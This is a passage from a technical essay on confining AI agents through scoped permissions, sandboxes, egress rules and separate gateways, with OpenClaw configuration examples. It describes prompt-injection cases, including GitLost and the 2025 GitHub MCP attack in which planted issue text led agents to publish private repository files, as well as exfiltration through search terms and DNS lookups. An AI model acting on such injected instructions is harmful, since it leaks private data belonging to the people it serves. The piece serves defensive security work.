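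Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models, rather than MiniScope, chose the permissions, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%. The researchers also found six existing connectors with more privilege than they needed. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time, but it takes up users' attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, its confirmation rate was 18–60%, depending on the type of user. MiniScope doesn't stop an injected instruction that stays within a scope the user has granted, so a stranger could still misuse permission to send mail.

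A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's optimisation always picks an answer, but that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether it is the only one. Suppose the bug agent has to read one bug report, and the code host offers two scopes. One covers every issue in a single repository, and the other covers only bug reports, but in all repositories. Either is enough for the task, but neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide which excess access would do less harm.

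An agent can also have too little authority. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) treats unneeded permissions and the failure to use required tools as two forms of the same imbalance. The paper's system verifies an agent's tools before deployment and filters them at each step.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* makes such a filter depend on risk. Each tool has a contract that states what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool stays hidden from the agent until the task requires it and the system has recorded a specific authorisation. The bug agent would not see `run_test` until the system had recorded that a developer had confirmed the crash.

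The test of this design used 100 simulated tools and a scripted agent that followed any injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, every attack worked. When the filter showed only the tools needed for the next step, 25% of attacks worked, and adding the risk check cut that to zero. The agent still completed all 182 tasks. Attack success also fell from 25% to zero with seven commercial and open models.

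The zero follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software has removed. The experiment shows that the tasks still get done, but only with the right settings. When the penalty for risk was too low, the filter blocked half the tasks that needed an authorised action. The protection also fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation, so the software can accept a developer's click as confirmation but not a comment in the thread saying "a developer has confirmed this".

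*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which fixed central rules apply whatever an individual agent decides. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database, and records how information moves between them. Its rules cover whole sequences of actions, so they can allow an agent to read the private repository or reply on the forum, but block a reply that follows such a read. In the paper's tests, no attack succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps applications apart, lost up to 34% in task success and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases. SEAgent assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy, which was not true of the fake skills on ClawHub.

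Jing's own design works like GitHub's staged writes, but for commands on a machine. A planner drafts an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the log. An approval covers the exact bytes of the file to be run and works only once. An earlier version checked only the description of the action, and in two of seven test attempts, an attacker deleted a decoy by swapping the file after approval.

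The benchmark has 313 cases, 54 of them ordinary tasks. Among 117 disguised attacks that could actually run, 98.3% succeeded without any control, 43.6% with a simple gate, and 30.8% with all four roles in place. Adding the operating system's sandbox reduced this to 7.7%. The system also wrongly denied six of the 54 ordinary tasks, mainly because the gate allowed writes to folders where the sandbox did not. The 7.7% figure is based on a model of how the sandbox behaves. In a run on the real sandbox, 7.6% of 66 attacks succeeded, although the model and the real sandbox often disagreed on individual cases.

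| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Wrongly denied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | No rate given | About as many as without it |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | No rate given | About as many as without it |
| Risk-aware filter, simulated tools | 100% → 0% | 0% of tasks that needed authorisation | 100% |
| SEAgent, several benchmarks | 0% with the system | Very low in most tests | About as many as without it |
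| Jing's four roles and sandbox | 98.3% → 7.7% | 11.1% of ordinary tasks | 88.9% of ordinary tasks |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because Progent's figures include cases where the model ignored the injection by itself, while Jing's tests begin after the agent has produced the dangerous command.

### When nobody knows what the agent will need

All this depends on knowing what a task requires. Ji and colleagues define an attack as any action outside the minimal set for the user's request, but concede that this set is often not known in advance. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks. The agent learns that it has to read other messages and post a summary on Slack only after it opens the email, so no policy written beforehand could have been both complete and minimal.

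For a general assistant, I see no way around this in principle, but a rough list still removes most of the danger. With updates switched off, Progent's first policy cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, because it was fairly clear from most requests what the task needed. With updates on, only 6% of them expanded permissions. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so a general assistant would probably have to ask for additional permissions more often.

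Someone also has to be available to approve a request for more permissions. A programmer at a keyboard can do so in seconds, but the forum agent may be working at three in the morning, when the maintainer is likely away. Refusing the request and leaving the thread for the maintainer is safer, since a late answer on a help forum does little harm.

The operator can also deny some permissions without predicting what the task will need. The forum agent, for example, will never need the key to the build machine, whatever a stranger asks. Progent has generic policies for this, which apply to every task and override any task-specific policy. The operator can also make the agent less general, as one developer in *The Perils of Agency* did by replacing an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". Most public jobs, such as answering questions or sorting bug reports, are narrow enough for that,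 so the objection is weaker for them than for a personal assistant.

### Accounts and tokens

A policy controls only the calls that pass through it. For example, Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent, but then it doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools. Limits on a credential are more robust because the platform enforces them, even against an intruder who has bypassed the operator's software.

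The forum agent should have its own account with an ordinary member's rights, mainly because a token can't normally do more than the account behind it. A separate account also lets readers see which posts came from the agent, and lets the maintainer suspend the agent without being locked out. Reading and posting should use separate tokens, so that the part of the system that reads strangers' text never holds the posting token.

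Platforms don't always offer a scope narrow enough for one task. GitHub's permission for comments is broad, for example, and so are its older tokens. Scopes for reading data have the same problem. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps from Google's marketplace and suggests that Google's scopes are so coarse that apps have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves.

If no token scope allows posting alone, the operator can give the broad token to a small program that only lets the agent post, as GitHub's posting job does. Using a separate account for the agent limits the damage if that program has a fault. Any member of a public forum can reply, so the account needs no special role, and without one even a broad token can't delete other people's threads.

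Tokens should also expire quickly. If Cline's stolen npm token had lasted only an hour, it would have been useless by the time of the false release. *CreepScope* (2026) treats expiry as a separate property from checking each use. It may be right to let the bug agent read a customer's report on Monday but wrong to leave that access in place on Friday. Expiry does little against someone who controls the agent while it is working, because the system will keep issuing fresh tokens.

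### Modest permissions that add up

The forum agent reads strangers' posts and can reply in public. The bug agent reads strangers' crash reports and the private repository, but can write only to the developers. Each meets two of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta.

Suppose the maintainer lets the forum agent ask the bug agent whether a crash is already known. A stranger's post can shape the question, the bug agent can look up the answer in the private repository, and the forum agent can publish it. Together the two agents meet all three conditions, though neither has gained a new tool or token. Combining their permission lists would not reveal this either, because the combined list would contain "read a private report" and "reply on the forum" but no entry for publishing a private report. Publishing one requires using both permissions in sequence, with a channel between the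 agents.

Ji and colleagues trace two versions of the problem to Android phones. In a confused deputy attack, an app without permission to see the user's location gets the location from the settings app. In collusion, one app reads the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another that has internet access. A shared folder or forum thread could serve as the channel between agents, as Cline's build cache did between two workflows.

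*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage, across all the agents in an organisation. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations to the limits set by an agent's role and current task. SEAgent instead tracks how information moves while the agents run. None of this is settled, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, named limits on combined authority as one of the two main gaps.

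Approvals can fail in the same way. Jing cites an industry warning that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, while agents can approve their own by routing them through one another. If the forum agent can send messages to the agent that approves its posts, a stranger may be able to persuade both. The simplest arrangement for the company is a one-way flow in which the bug agent may read the forum, its notes go only to the developers, and nothing it writes returns to the forum agent.

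### What official and industry guidance asks for

The guidance broadly supports putting these controls outside the model. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a verification standard for AI systems called AISVS. Jing reports that it requires application logic or a policy engine, rather than the model's own judgement, to enforce access decisions for an agent's actions. The general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards institute, includes separation of duties and the protection of audit records. A draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further and proposes that an agent state what it intends to do and receive a grant for that purpose only, with a limited scope and an end date. This leaves a record to compare with what the agent did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also calls for strict privilege controls, but gives less detail on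 the mechanism.

Amazon Web Services' *Secure agent tool usage* similarly advises operators to authorise every tool call against a declared policy before it runs, and to pass along the identity of both the agent and the user who made the request. On a public forum, that user is a stranger. A system that followed this advice properly would check whether the stranger is allowed to have a test run on the build machine, and would refuse even though the company's own agent made the call.

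## How are shell, browser and network access confined in practice?

OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant behind many of the agents on Moltbook, can also make an agent's tools depend on who sent the request. But OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* warns operators not to rely on this to keep hostile users apart, because the check covers only the person who sent the current request. Suppose the maintainer owns an agent and asks it in a group chat to summarise the last twenty messages. The agent gets the owner's tools, but its context now contains text from everyone who wrote those messages, and any of them might steer what it does with those tools.

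OpenClaw connects to chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord through a central program called the gateway. The gateway holds the accounts and settings, passes each message to an agent and applies the rules about tools.

### One trust boundary per gateway

A trust boundary is a point where requests pass between components with different authority and software can enforce a rule. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws this boundary around the whole gateway. One gateway can serve a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, but OpenClaw does not support sharing a gateway among people who might attack one another.

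A tool call runs with the agent's permissions, no matter who prompted it. If an agent has a shell, an email account and a posting right, everyone who can message the agent can try to use all three. OpenClaw keeps conversations under separate labels, but it uses the labels to route messages, not to check permissions.

OpenClaw's default settings give anyone who can message the agent a great deal of access to the operator's machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox as optional and off by default, so tools run directly on that machine, and the agent can run shell commands there without anyone's approval. OpenClaw compensates by limiting who can reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a gateway on an ordinary machine accepts connections only from that machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner must approve. This works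 well for a personal assistant, but in a public help room strangers are supposed to write to the agent, so the operator has to reduce what the agent can do.

OpenClaw does not count a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a tool policy, a login check or a sandbox. This fits its advice to assume that people can manipulate the model, but it means much depends on how the operator configures those controls.

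### Tool lists and containers

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* distinguishes three controls. The tool policy determines which tools an agent can call, and the sandbox determines where they run. "Elevated" mode lets chosen senders run shell commands outside the sandbox, so an operator should keep it off for a public agent.

The quickest way to set a tool policy is to choose one of the four profiles in OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

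| Profile | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Session status and gateway maintenance |
| Coding | Files, shell, web access, sessions, memory and scheduled jobs |
| Messaging | Messages, sessions, sub-agents and gateway maintenance |
| Full | Every tool, including optional ones from plugins |

The messaging profile allows more than sending messages. It also lets an agent read and message other sessions (stored conversations), start sub-agents, and use the tools of any server that the operator has connected through the Model Context Protocol. Those tools could include one for running database queries or sending email. If the operator sets no profile, the agent gets all the built-in tools.

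OpenClaw operators can list allowed and denied tools for the whole gateway or for one agent. Once an allowlist has an entry, OpenClaw blocks every tool that isn't on it. A denial always overrides a permission, and OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* adds that a later list cannot restore a tool that an earlier one denied. For example, if the gateway denies `exec`, the shell tool, an agent whose own list allows `exec` still cannot use it.

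These lists filter tools by name, not by what each tool can do. An agent with `exec` but without `write` can still change files by running a shell command. Denying `write` also does not block `apply_patch`, another tool that changes files.

The sandbox limits what a shell command can reach. With its default settings, OpenClaw's *Docker backend* runs commands in a container with no network access, a read-only system disk and none of the special privileges that Linux can grant a process. The container doesn't inherit the host's environment variables, where operators often keep keys, and by default it can't see the agent's ordinary working folder.

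The gateway stays on the host, and OpenClaw says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". Operators can also weaken the sandbox by accident. If they share a folder from the host without setting the access mode, the container can write to it. Sharing the socket that controls Docker effectively gives the container control of the host. The `non-main` setting leaves the agent's main conversation outside the sandbox, so a public agent needs `all`.

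### A public agent and a private one

Suppose the company opens a help room on Discord for a few testers it knows, and uses OpenClaw to run a help agent there. The bug agent, which works on the private code, takes requests from the developers on Slack. The part of the configuration that separates the two could look like this:

```json5
{
  tools: {
    sessions: { visibility: "self" },
    agentToAgent: { enabled: false },
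  },
  agents: {
    entries: {
      help: {
        workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace-help",
        sandbox: { mode: "all", scope: "agent", workspaceAccess: "ro" },
        tools: {
          allow: ["read", "message"],
          message: { crossContext: {
            allowWithinProvider: false, allowAcrossProviders: false } },
        },
      },
      bugs: {
        workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace-bugs",
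        sandbox: { mode: "all", scope: "agent", workspaceAccess: "rw" },
        tools: {
          allow: ["read", "write", "edit", "exec", "message"],
          message: { crossContext: {
            allowWithinProvider: false, allowAcrossProviders: false } },
        },
      },
    },
  },
  bindings: [
    { agentId: "help", match: { channel: "discord", accountId: "*" } },
    { agentId: "bugs", match: { channel: "slack", accountId: "*" } },
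  ],
}
```

The help agent can send messages and read a folder with a copy of the public documentation. If it didn't need the documentation, the maintainer could remove `read` and leave it only messaging. The bug agent has a shell and a copy of the private repository. Because it reads crash reports from strangers, it runs in a container without network access.

The `crossContext` lines matter most for the bug agent. By default, an agent with the message tool can send to other conversations, including those on other chat services connected to the same gateway. A hostile crash report could therefore get the bug agent to post private code in the Discord room, where it was never meant to post. Taking the container off the network wouldn't prevent this, because the gateway delivers the messages from outside the container. With both settings at `false`, each agent can send only to the conversation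 it is in.

The first block closes another path between the agents. By default, any agent with session tools that runs outside a sandbox can read and message every session on the gateway, so a private agent on the host could pick up a stranger's instructions by searching old conversations. Neither agent in the example has session tools, so the block is a second safeguard in case the maintainer adds them later.

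The example public agent in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* has less protection. Its allowlist includes the tools for messaging other sessions and starting sub-agents, although the same page says to deny both to agents that handle untrusted content. An operator who copies the example should remove these tools.

### When the agents need separate gateways

This configuration is reasonable as long as the company trusts everyone who can write to either agent. If the company opens the Discord room to the public, OpenClaw's rule is to use separate gateways, ideally under separate operating system users or on separate machines.

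One reason is that all the barriers in the example depend on the same gateway working correctly. *OpenClaw*, an advisory in the public software vulnerability database OSV, describes a case in which it did not. When an account sent a chat command to change settings, OpenClaw checked whether that account was allowed to change settings, but didn't consistently check the account whose settings would change. An authorised sender on one account could therefore change the settings of another account on the same gateway, even if the operator had forbidden such changes there.

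Running two gateways helps only if their credentials are also separate. The public gateway should have the Discord account and no access to Slack or the private repository, and the private gateway should have no Discord account. Then the bug agent can't post in the help room through its message tool, even if somebody misconfigures `crossContext`. If both gateways used the same powerful GitHub token, an intruder in either could use it.

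Separate operating system users keep the two sets of files apart, but both users still share a machine and its network connection. If the public agent has a shell or a browser, a separate machine that can't reach the build machine is better. The help agent has neither, so a separate user may be enough at first. However, OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway process, so a fault in one could expose everything the help agent's user can reach.

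For companies that host assistants for several customers, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes a tool that gives each customer a "cell", a full gateway in its own container with separate credentials, stored data and chat accounts. OpenClaw still labels the tool experimental.

### Limiting where traffic can go

A container with no network access works for the bug agent until it has to download a software package or read a GitHub issue. The usual solution is default-deny egress, which blocks all outbound traffic except to a list of approved destinations.

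OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip maker NVIDIA that OpenClaw can use in place of Docker, also checks which program is making the connection. As NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* explains, the operator writes a policy in blocks, each of which lists some destinations and some programs. OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the program appear in the same block. If *Bᵢ* is the set of programs in block *i* and *Dᵢ* the set of destinations, the permitted pairs are

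(*B₁* × *D₁*) ∪ (*B₂* × *D₂*) ∪ …

The example in NVIDIA's *What is the best way to scope per-tool permissions for AI agents* has two blocks. One lets `pip` and `uv`, which install Python packages, connect to the package index PyPI. The other lets Claude Code and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, connect to GitHub's API. Together they permit four pairs of program and destination. Merging the blocks would permit eight, and a package installer could then send data to GitHub.

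The binding stops a downloaded script from opening its own connection to GitHub. It is less useful if the script can start `gh`, because the connection then comes from a permitted program. This is the confused deputy problem again, with `gh` as the deputy. The operator can reduce this risk with OpenShell's rules for web requests. A proxy decrypts each request and checks its method and path, so a policy can permit GET, which normally only reads, and block POST, PATCH and DELETE.

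A proxy can also keep API keys away from the agent. Docker (2026) describes a sandbox for OpenClaw that runs the agent in a small virtual machine. A proxy outside that machine adds the API key to the agent's requests, much as GitHub's credential proxy does.

When an agent tries to reach a destination that isn't on the list, NVIDIA's OpenShell shows the blocked request to the operator, who can approve or deny it. NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal policy and expanding it from the log of blocked connections. But a stranger may have told the agent to try a blocked address, so even repeated requests to that address don't prove that the task needs it.

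Anthropic warns that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, including its network rules, does not apply to built-in file tools, connected tool servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). These all run directly on the host, so the operator has to put the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine to confine them.

### Allowed sites that accept posts

Anthropic cautions on the same page that any permitted outbound connection can leak data the agent can read. The risk is clearest with sites where anyone can publish. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, NemoClaw, its package for running OpenClaw inside OpenShell, comes with a list of allowed destinations that includes GitHub, Telegram and the npm registry. These are all useful to a coding assistant, but they also accept content from users.

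Removing the agent's own credentials doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from stealing files through GitHub. The attacker can open a GitHub account, create a token for it and include the token in the injected instructions. If the agent can send any request to GitHub, it can then use the token to copy private files into the attacker's repository. The firewall allows the traffic because GitHub is an approved site, and the operator's account shows no unusual activity.

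The table gives some ways to narrow such permissions.

| Allowed site | Why an agent might need it | How data could get out | A narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Read documentation | Comment, issue or file in a repository | Read requests for one repository |
| Telegram | Report to the operator | Message to the attacker's chat | Delivery by the gateway to one fixed chat |
| npm | Download packages | New package published with the attacker's token | Downloads only |
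| Search engine | Find public information | Search terms that the attacker can monitor | No searches after reading private data |

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits used the search engine route in tests of browsers with built-in agents. It had an agent search Google for private data combined with rare words. Google's reporting tool shows website owners which searches led to their site, so an attacker with a page about those rare words could read the data there.

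They also got data out through name lookups, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. An agent allowed to visit Wikipedia looked up a made-up address ending in `wikipedia.org`, with the data in the first part of the name. Anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read that data. Egress rules therefore need to cover name lookups as well as connections.

An agent that must post has to keep some way to send data out. The help agent does this through the Discord room, so its folder contains only documentation that was already public.

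### Browsers and logged-in sessions

A browser is harder to confine than a shell because it needs network access. OpenClaw can run a browser in a container, but doesn't support the "no network" setting for the browser's container. The browser may also be logged in to accounts.

Trail of Bits divides the surroundings of a browser agent into four trust zones:

- the chat context, where the agent keeps its conversation and working notes;
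- third-party servers, chiefly the provider of the language model;
- browsing origins, meaning the websites the user visits, each with its own private data;
- the external network, which includes the attacker's pages.

Each tool moves data between zones. An attack that steals data from another site needs three such movements, which match the lethal trifecta: the attacker's text enters the chat context, private data enters the same context, and a request sends the private data to the external network.

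Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in which a web page told the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find a name and load a URL containing it. The attack worked because the browsers automatically reused the user's login cookies for the agent's requests. The researchers found such weaknesses in several browsers, which they don't name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

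Browsers have long guarded against a similar attack by ordinary web pages. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one site generally can't read another site's data. An agent gets around this rule because it can read both sites and put their data into a single context.

A login usually grants both reading and posting rights. The operator can often give a program a read-only API token, but a session cookie normally carries all of the user's permissions. If the forum agent logs in to read a members-only thread, the same session lets it reply, send direct messages and change the account's settings. A rule in the agent's software could block clicks on the "Post" button, but the agent might still submit the form by pressing Enter or by loading a URL that triggers the same action.

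The simplest precaution is a separate browser profile with its own cookies. OpenClaw offers a profile named `openclaw`, which is separate from the user's personal one, and another named `user`, which connects to the user's signed-in Chrome session. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends the dedicated profile and advises operators to keep sandboxed agents away from the host's browser. A separate profile protects the maintainer's webmail, but the agent can still post on the forum as well as read it once it logs in to its own forum account there.

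Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in an isolated, logged-out browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. The agent then can't open the user's private pages or act under the user's name. It also can't use services that need a login, which are much of the appeal of agentic browsers. But it can still leak anything that reached its context some other way, such as a file the user attached.

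For greater flexibility, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a set *O* of the origins that have contributed to the conversation, and count each attached file as an origin of its own. It would allow a request to site *r* only if

*O* ⊆ {*r*}

Before the agent has read any site, it can send requests anywhere. After it has read one site, it can send requests only to that site. Once it has read two, it can send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output. Web search would be available only at the start, since its results come from many sites.

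The rule would stop a stranger's post from sending the forum agent to webmail. It would also stop the agent from opening the documentation if it were on another site, so the agent would need a separate tool to fetch it or a local copy to start with. Trail of Bits says the idea needs more research and reports no test of how many ordinary tasks the rule would prevent.

Limiting an agent by site also can't stop an attack that stays on one site. In one test, researchers sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages. The proposed rule would block the agent from sending these to an outside address. But if the agent had a tool for using the page, it could also send them through Instagram's own chat, which the rule would allow because reading and replying on Instagram are both requests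 to the same origin.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What a hostile page can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own profile | Very little | Use every account that is logged in |
| Separate profile with the agent's account | The user's accounts | Read and post as the agent |
| Logged-out browser | All accounts | Leak other data in the context |
| Requests limited to one site | Accounts on other sites | Misuse the account on that site |

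The arrangements work best together. The forum agent could read public pages in a logged-out browser and publish through a staged write. If the forum has no API, the program that posts would need its own logged-in browser, but it could follow a fixed script that opens the right thread and submits the text without a model reading the page.

### Why lists of forbidden items fail

All these controls depend on someone listing the right things. OpenClaw's developers once kept a list of settings that agents must not change. An agent could propose changes to the gateway's configuration through an owner-only tool, and a guard rejected any that affected a listed setting.

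OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a list of protected settings, which the developers maintained by hand. The list lacked newer settings for running commands, routing network traffic and forwarding credentials, so the guard let agents change them. Someone who injected instructions into an agent with access to the gateway configuration tool could have loosened the operator's controls, and the changes would have survived a restart. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity, even though only the owner's agent could reach the tool, because OpenClaw does not trust the model.

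Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist of a few settings for prompts, models and when the agent answers a mention, and the guard rejected changes to anything else. In OpenClaw's later documentation, the tool cannot write settings, and agents have to request lasting changes through a separate helper. An agent in the default full-access mode can use the helper to make permitted changes without a person's approval, so a public agent shouldn't have it.

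A denylist fails silently when an update adds dangerous settings. Suppose the list names all 20 of a program's dangerous settings, and the next version adds ten settings, three of them dangerous. If nobody updates the list, an agent can change those three. With an allowlist, the agent can't change any of the ten. Somebody may complain that a harmless new setting doesn't work, but that at least alerts the operator to the omission.

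OpenClaw's other lists have the same weakness. The hardened baseline starts from the messaging profile and denies `sessions_send` by name. It doesn't name `conversations_send`, which is also in the profile, though its other limits on sessions may cover it. The sandbox has a useful check that blocks sharing of folders that commonly hold credentials, such as `.ssh` and `.aws`, but the check wouldn't catch the forum token in the maintainer's project folder.

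An allowlist can also become too broad if its entries are categories. An entry for all messaging tools will admit any messaging tool that a later version adds. OpenClaw's strictest setting, `gatewayPolicy`, therefore rejects wildcards and groups and requires the operator to name each tool. For tools that can do several things, the operator also has to name each permitted action. OpenClaw checks the call after running any add-on code that could alter it, so an add-on can't turn an approved request into a forbidden one. The setting covers only tools that the model calls through OpenClaw, and doesn't restrict what a program does once the agent has started it.

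## What harm can an agent still do if it can only read and post?

An agent with no shell, browser or open network access can still publish anything it can read. In July 2026, Noma Security demonstrated this on GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which an agent submits a comment and a separate job posts it. In the attack, which Noma named GitLost, the agent copied text from a private repository into its comment, and the job posted it as designed.

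### GitLost

Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private. Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a note from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. Among other questions, they asked what the README file (a project's introductory text) said in one of the private repositories. The agent fetched the file and quoted it in a public reply. GitHub's safeguards against such leaks failed to stop this one.

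mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings from the public demonstration, and they look cautious. They let the agent read the code, issues and pull requests of the repository where the workflow ran, and the only write they allowed was a comment. The agent got its wider access from a separate read-only token that the researchers had created. Read-only access was enough because the attack didn't need to change anything in the private repository.

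Anyone who checked only the permissions in the workflow file would have missed this. GitHub documents a way to store such a token as a secret with a particular name, which the system picks up even if the file doesn't mention it. To learn what an agent can read, an operator has to check its tokens as well as its settings.

One set of rules controlled which repositories the agent could read, and another controlled which kinds of write it could request. As mcp.directory points out, neither compared the text of the comment with its source.

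The demonstration itself did little harm. Noma used its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), and the leaked README contained only a title and three words. Levi writes that an attacker needed no access or credentials and only had to open an issue and wait, though opening an issue does require a free GitHub account. Somebody also had to assign the issue, which a stranger normally can't do. Levi attributes the assignment to an automation, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did it themselves. The difference matters little if, as Levi found, the attack also works with other triggers, because many workflows start as soon as an issue arrives.

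### A flaw or a misconfiguration?

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability and blames a missing trust boundary between the operator's instructions and strangers' text. Several developers disagreed in comments that mcp.directory collected. One objected that the researchers had created the token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to the agent. "How is that a GitHub vulnerability?" the developer asked. Another pointed out that GitHub already advised operators in its documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible. A third compared the setup to giving secrets to a build job and then running that job on code from the public.

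The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added a warning that Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks writes in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards, but doesn't say what changed. The other accounts don't confirm the update, and Kiteworks sells a competing approach to agent security. GitHub had released no code fix when mcp.directory published its article.

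GitHub's documentation supports the critics on the main point. By default, an agent can read the current repository and all public ones, and an operator has to add a token before it can read any other private repository. On 11 June, a few weeks before the disclosure, GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that workflows could run with the token built into GitHub Actions instead of a stored personal access token. But the built-in token doesn't give access to other private repositories, so operators who want an agent to read across them still have to add one that does.

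According to the documentation, the agent's GitHub tools can read every repository the token can reach unless the operator limits them with the `allowed-repos` setting. An operator who adds a token so that the agent can read one private repository may therefore give it access to many more.

The system also lacked a control that GitHub had planned. GitHub Next wrote that Agentic Workflows labelled data from private repositories and tracked where it went, but did not yet stop it from reaching an unauthorised destination. With that control, the system could have refused to post the comment because it would have sent private data to a public destination, however the stranger phrased the request. FIDES uses its labels for the same kind of check.

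The operator's token caused the exposure, and GitHub's system lacked a check that would have contained it, so both descriptions are partly right. The argument that Noma rigged its own test is weaker because, as mcp.directory notes, any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. Nobody has counted how many organisations have created the same conditions by accident, which is the number that matters. Kiteworks cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which fewer than one in four organisations had formally adopted policies for creating and retiring AI identities. That makes forgotten tokens likely, but it doesn't measure how many agents hold one and also answer the public.

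GitHub has since released the system for general use. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the system's protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that an operator grants directly, so much still depends on how each workflow is configured.

### The GitHub MCP case of 2025

A similar attack had worked a year earlier on a system without staged writes. GitHub's MCP server, which gives a language model tools for working with GitHub, let a user's assistant read issues and submit pull requests with the user's own access. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, credits the attack to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They filed an issue in a public repository, where they complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and told the agent to read the README files of all the author's repositories.

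The text took effect only when the user asked the assistant to look through the open issues. BeyondMachines describes how the assistant could then read private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request to a public repository.

| | GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | GitLost, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What started the agent | A user's request to review issues | The assignment of an issue |
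| Source of the private access | The user's own GitHub access | An extra token in the workflow |
| What published the data | The agent, through its own tools | A separate job, at the agent's request |
| Where the data appeared | A pull request in a public repository | A comment on the public issue |

By 2026 GitHub had taken the posting credential away from the agent, which kept it from changing code or opening pull requests in other repositories. This was a real improvement, but the agent could still publish the README in one ordinary comment. In 2025 BeyondMachines passed on advice to limit which repositories an agent can access, and Noma gave much the same advice after GitLost.

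### What a public agent should not be able to read

An operator can apply the FIDES rule for public channels one step earlier, by letting the agent read only what all the readers of its posts may read. If *C* is the set of people who can read the channel and *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read item *x*, the agent may read *x* only if

*C* ⊆ *R*(*x*)

On an open forum, *C* is everyone, so the agent may read only public material. In a room for ten testers, it could also read documents that all ten are allowed to see.

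This rules out private repositories and customers' bug reports, but also some material that is easier to overlook:

- members-only threads, and posts that moderators have hidden or deleted;
- email and network addresses that forum software shows to administrators;
- unpublished drafts and reports of security flaws;
- logs, stored conversations and memory from private work;
- notes from other agents that can read any of these.

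Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that a private repository was only ever an organisational boundary, which held while all its readers were employees. He advises assuming that one well-written issue could cause an agent to publish anything it can read there. A commenter quoted by mcp.directory suggests treating the agent as another interface for the person who writes to it, with no permissions that person lacks. Under either suggestion, an agent that takes messages from strangers on a public forum should be able to read only public data.

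The forum agent's workflow could state the limit like this:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [repos, discussions]
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
```

With `current`, the agent's GitHub tools can read only the repository that holds the documentation. `public` would also block private repositories, but it would let the agent read every public repository on GitHub, and anyone can put instructions in one of those. The operator should also leave out any extra token, because `allowed-repos` restricts only the GitHub tools, not private files that reach the agent some other way.

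The last line removes a protection. In public repositories, GitHub normally shows an agent only content that comes from owners, members and collaborators or that a maintainer has approved. A help agent has to read questions from newcomers, so its operator has to loosen this filter. The filter is meant to keep out hostile text, and restoring it would not protect private data, because GitHub treats everything in a private repository as approved.

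### Posts that carry messages for other readers

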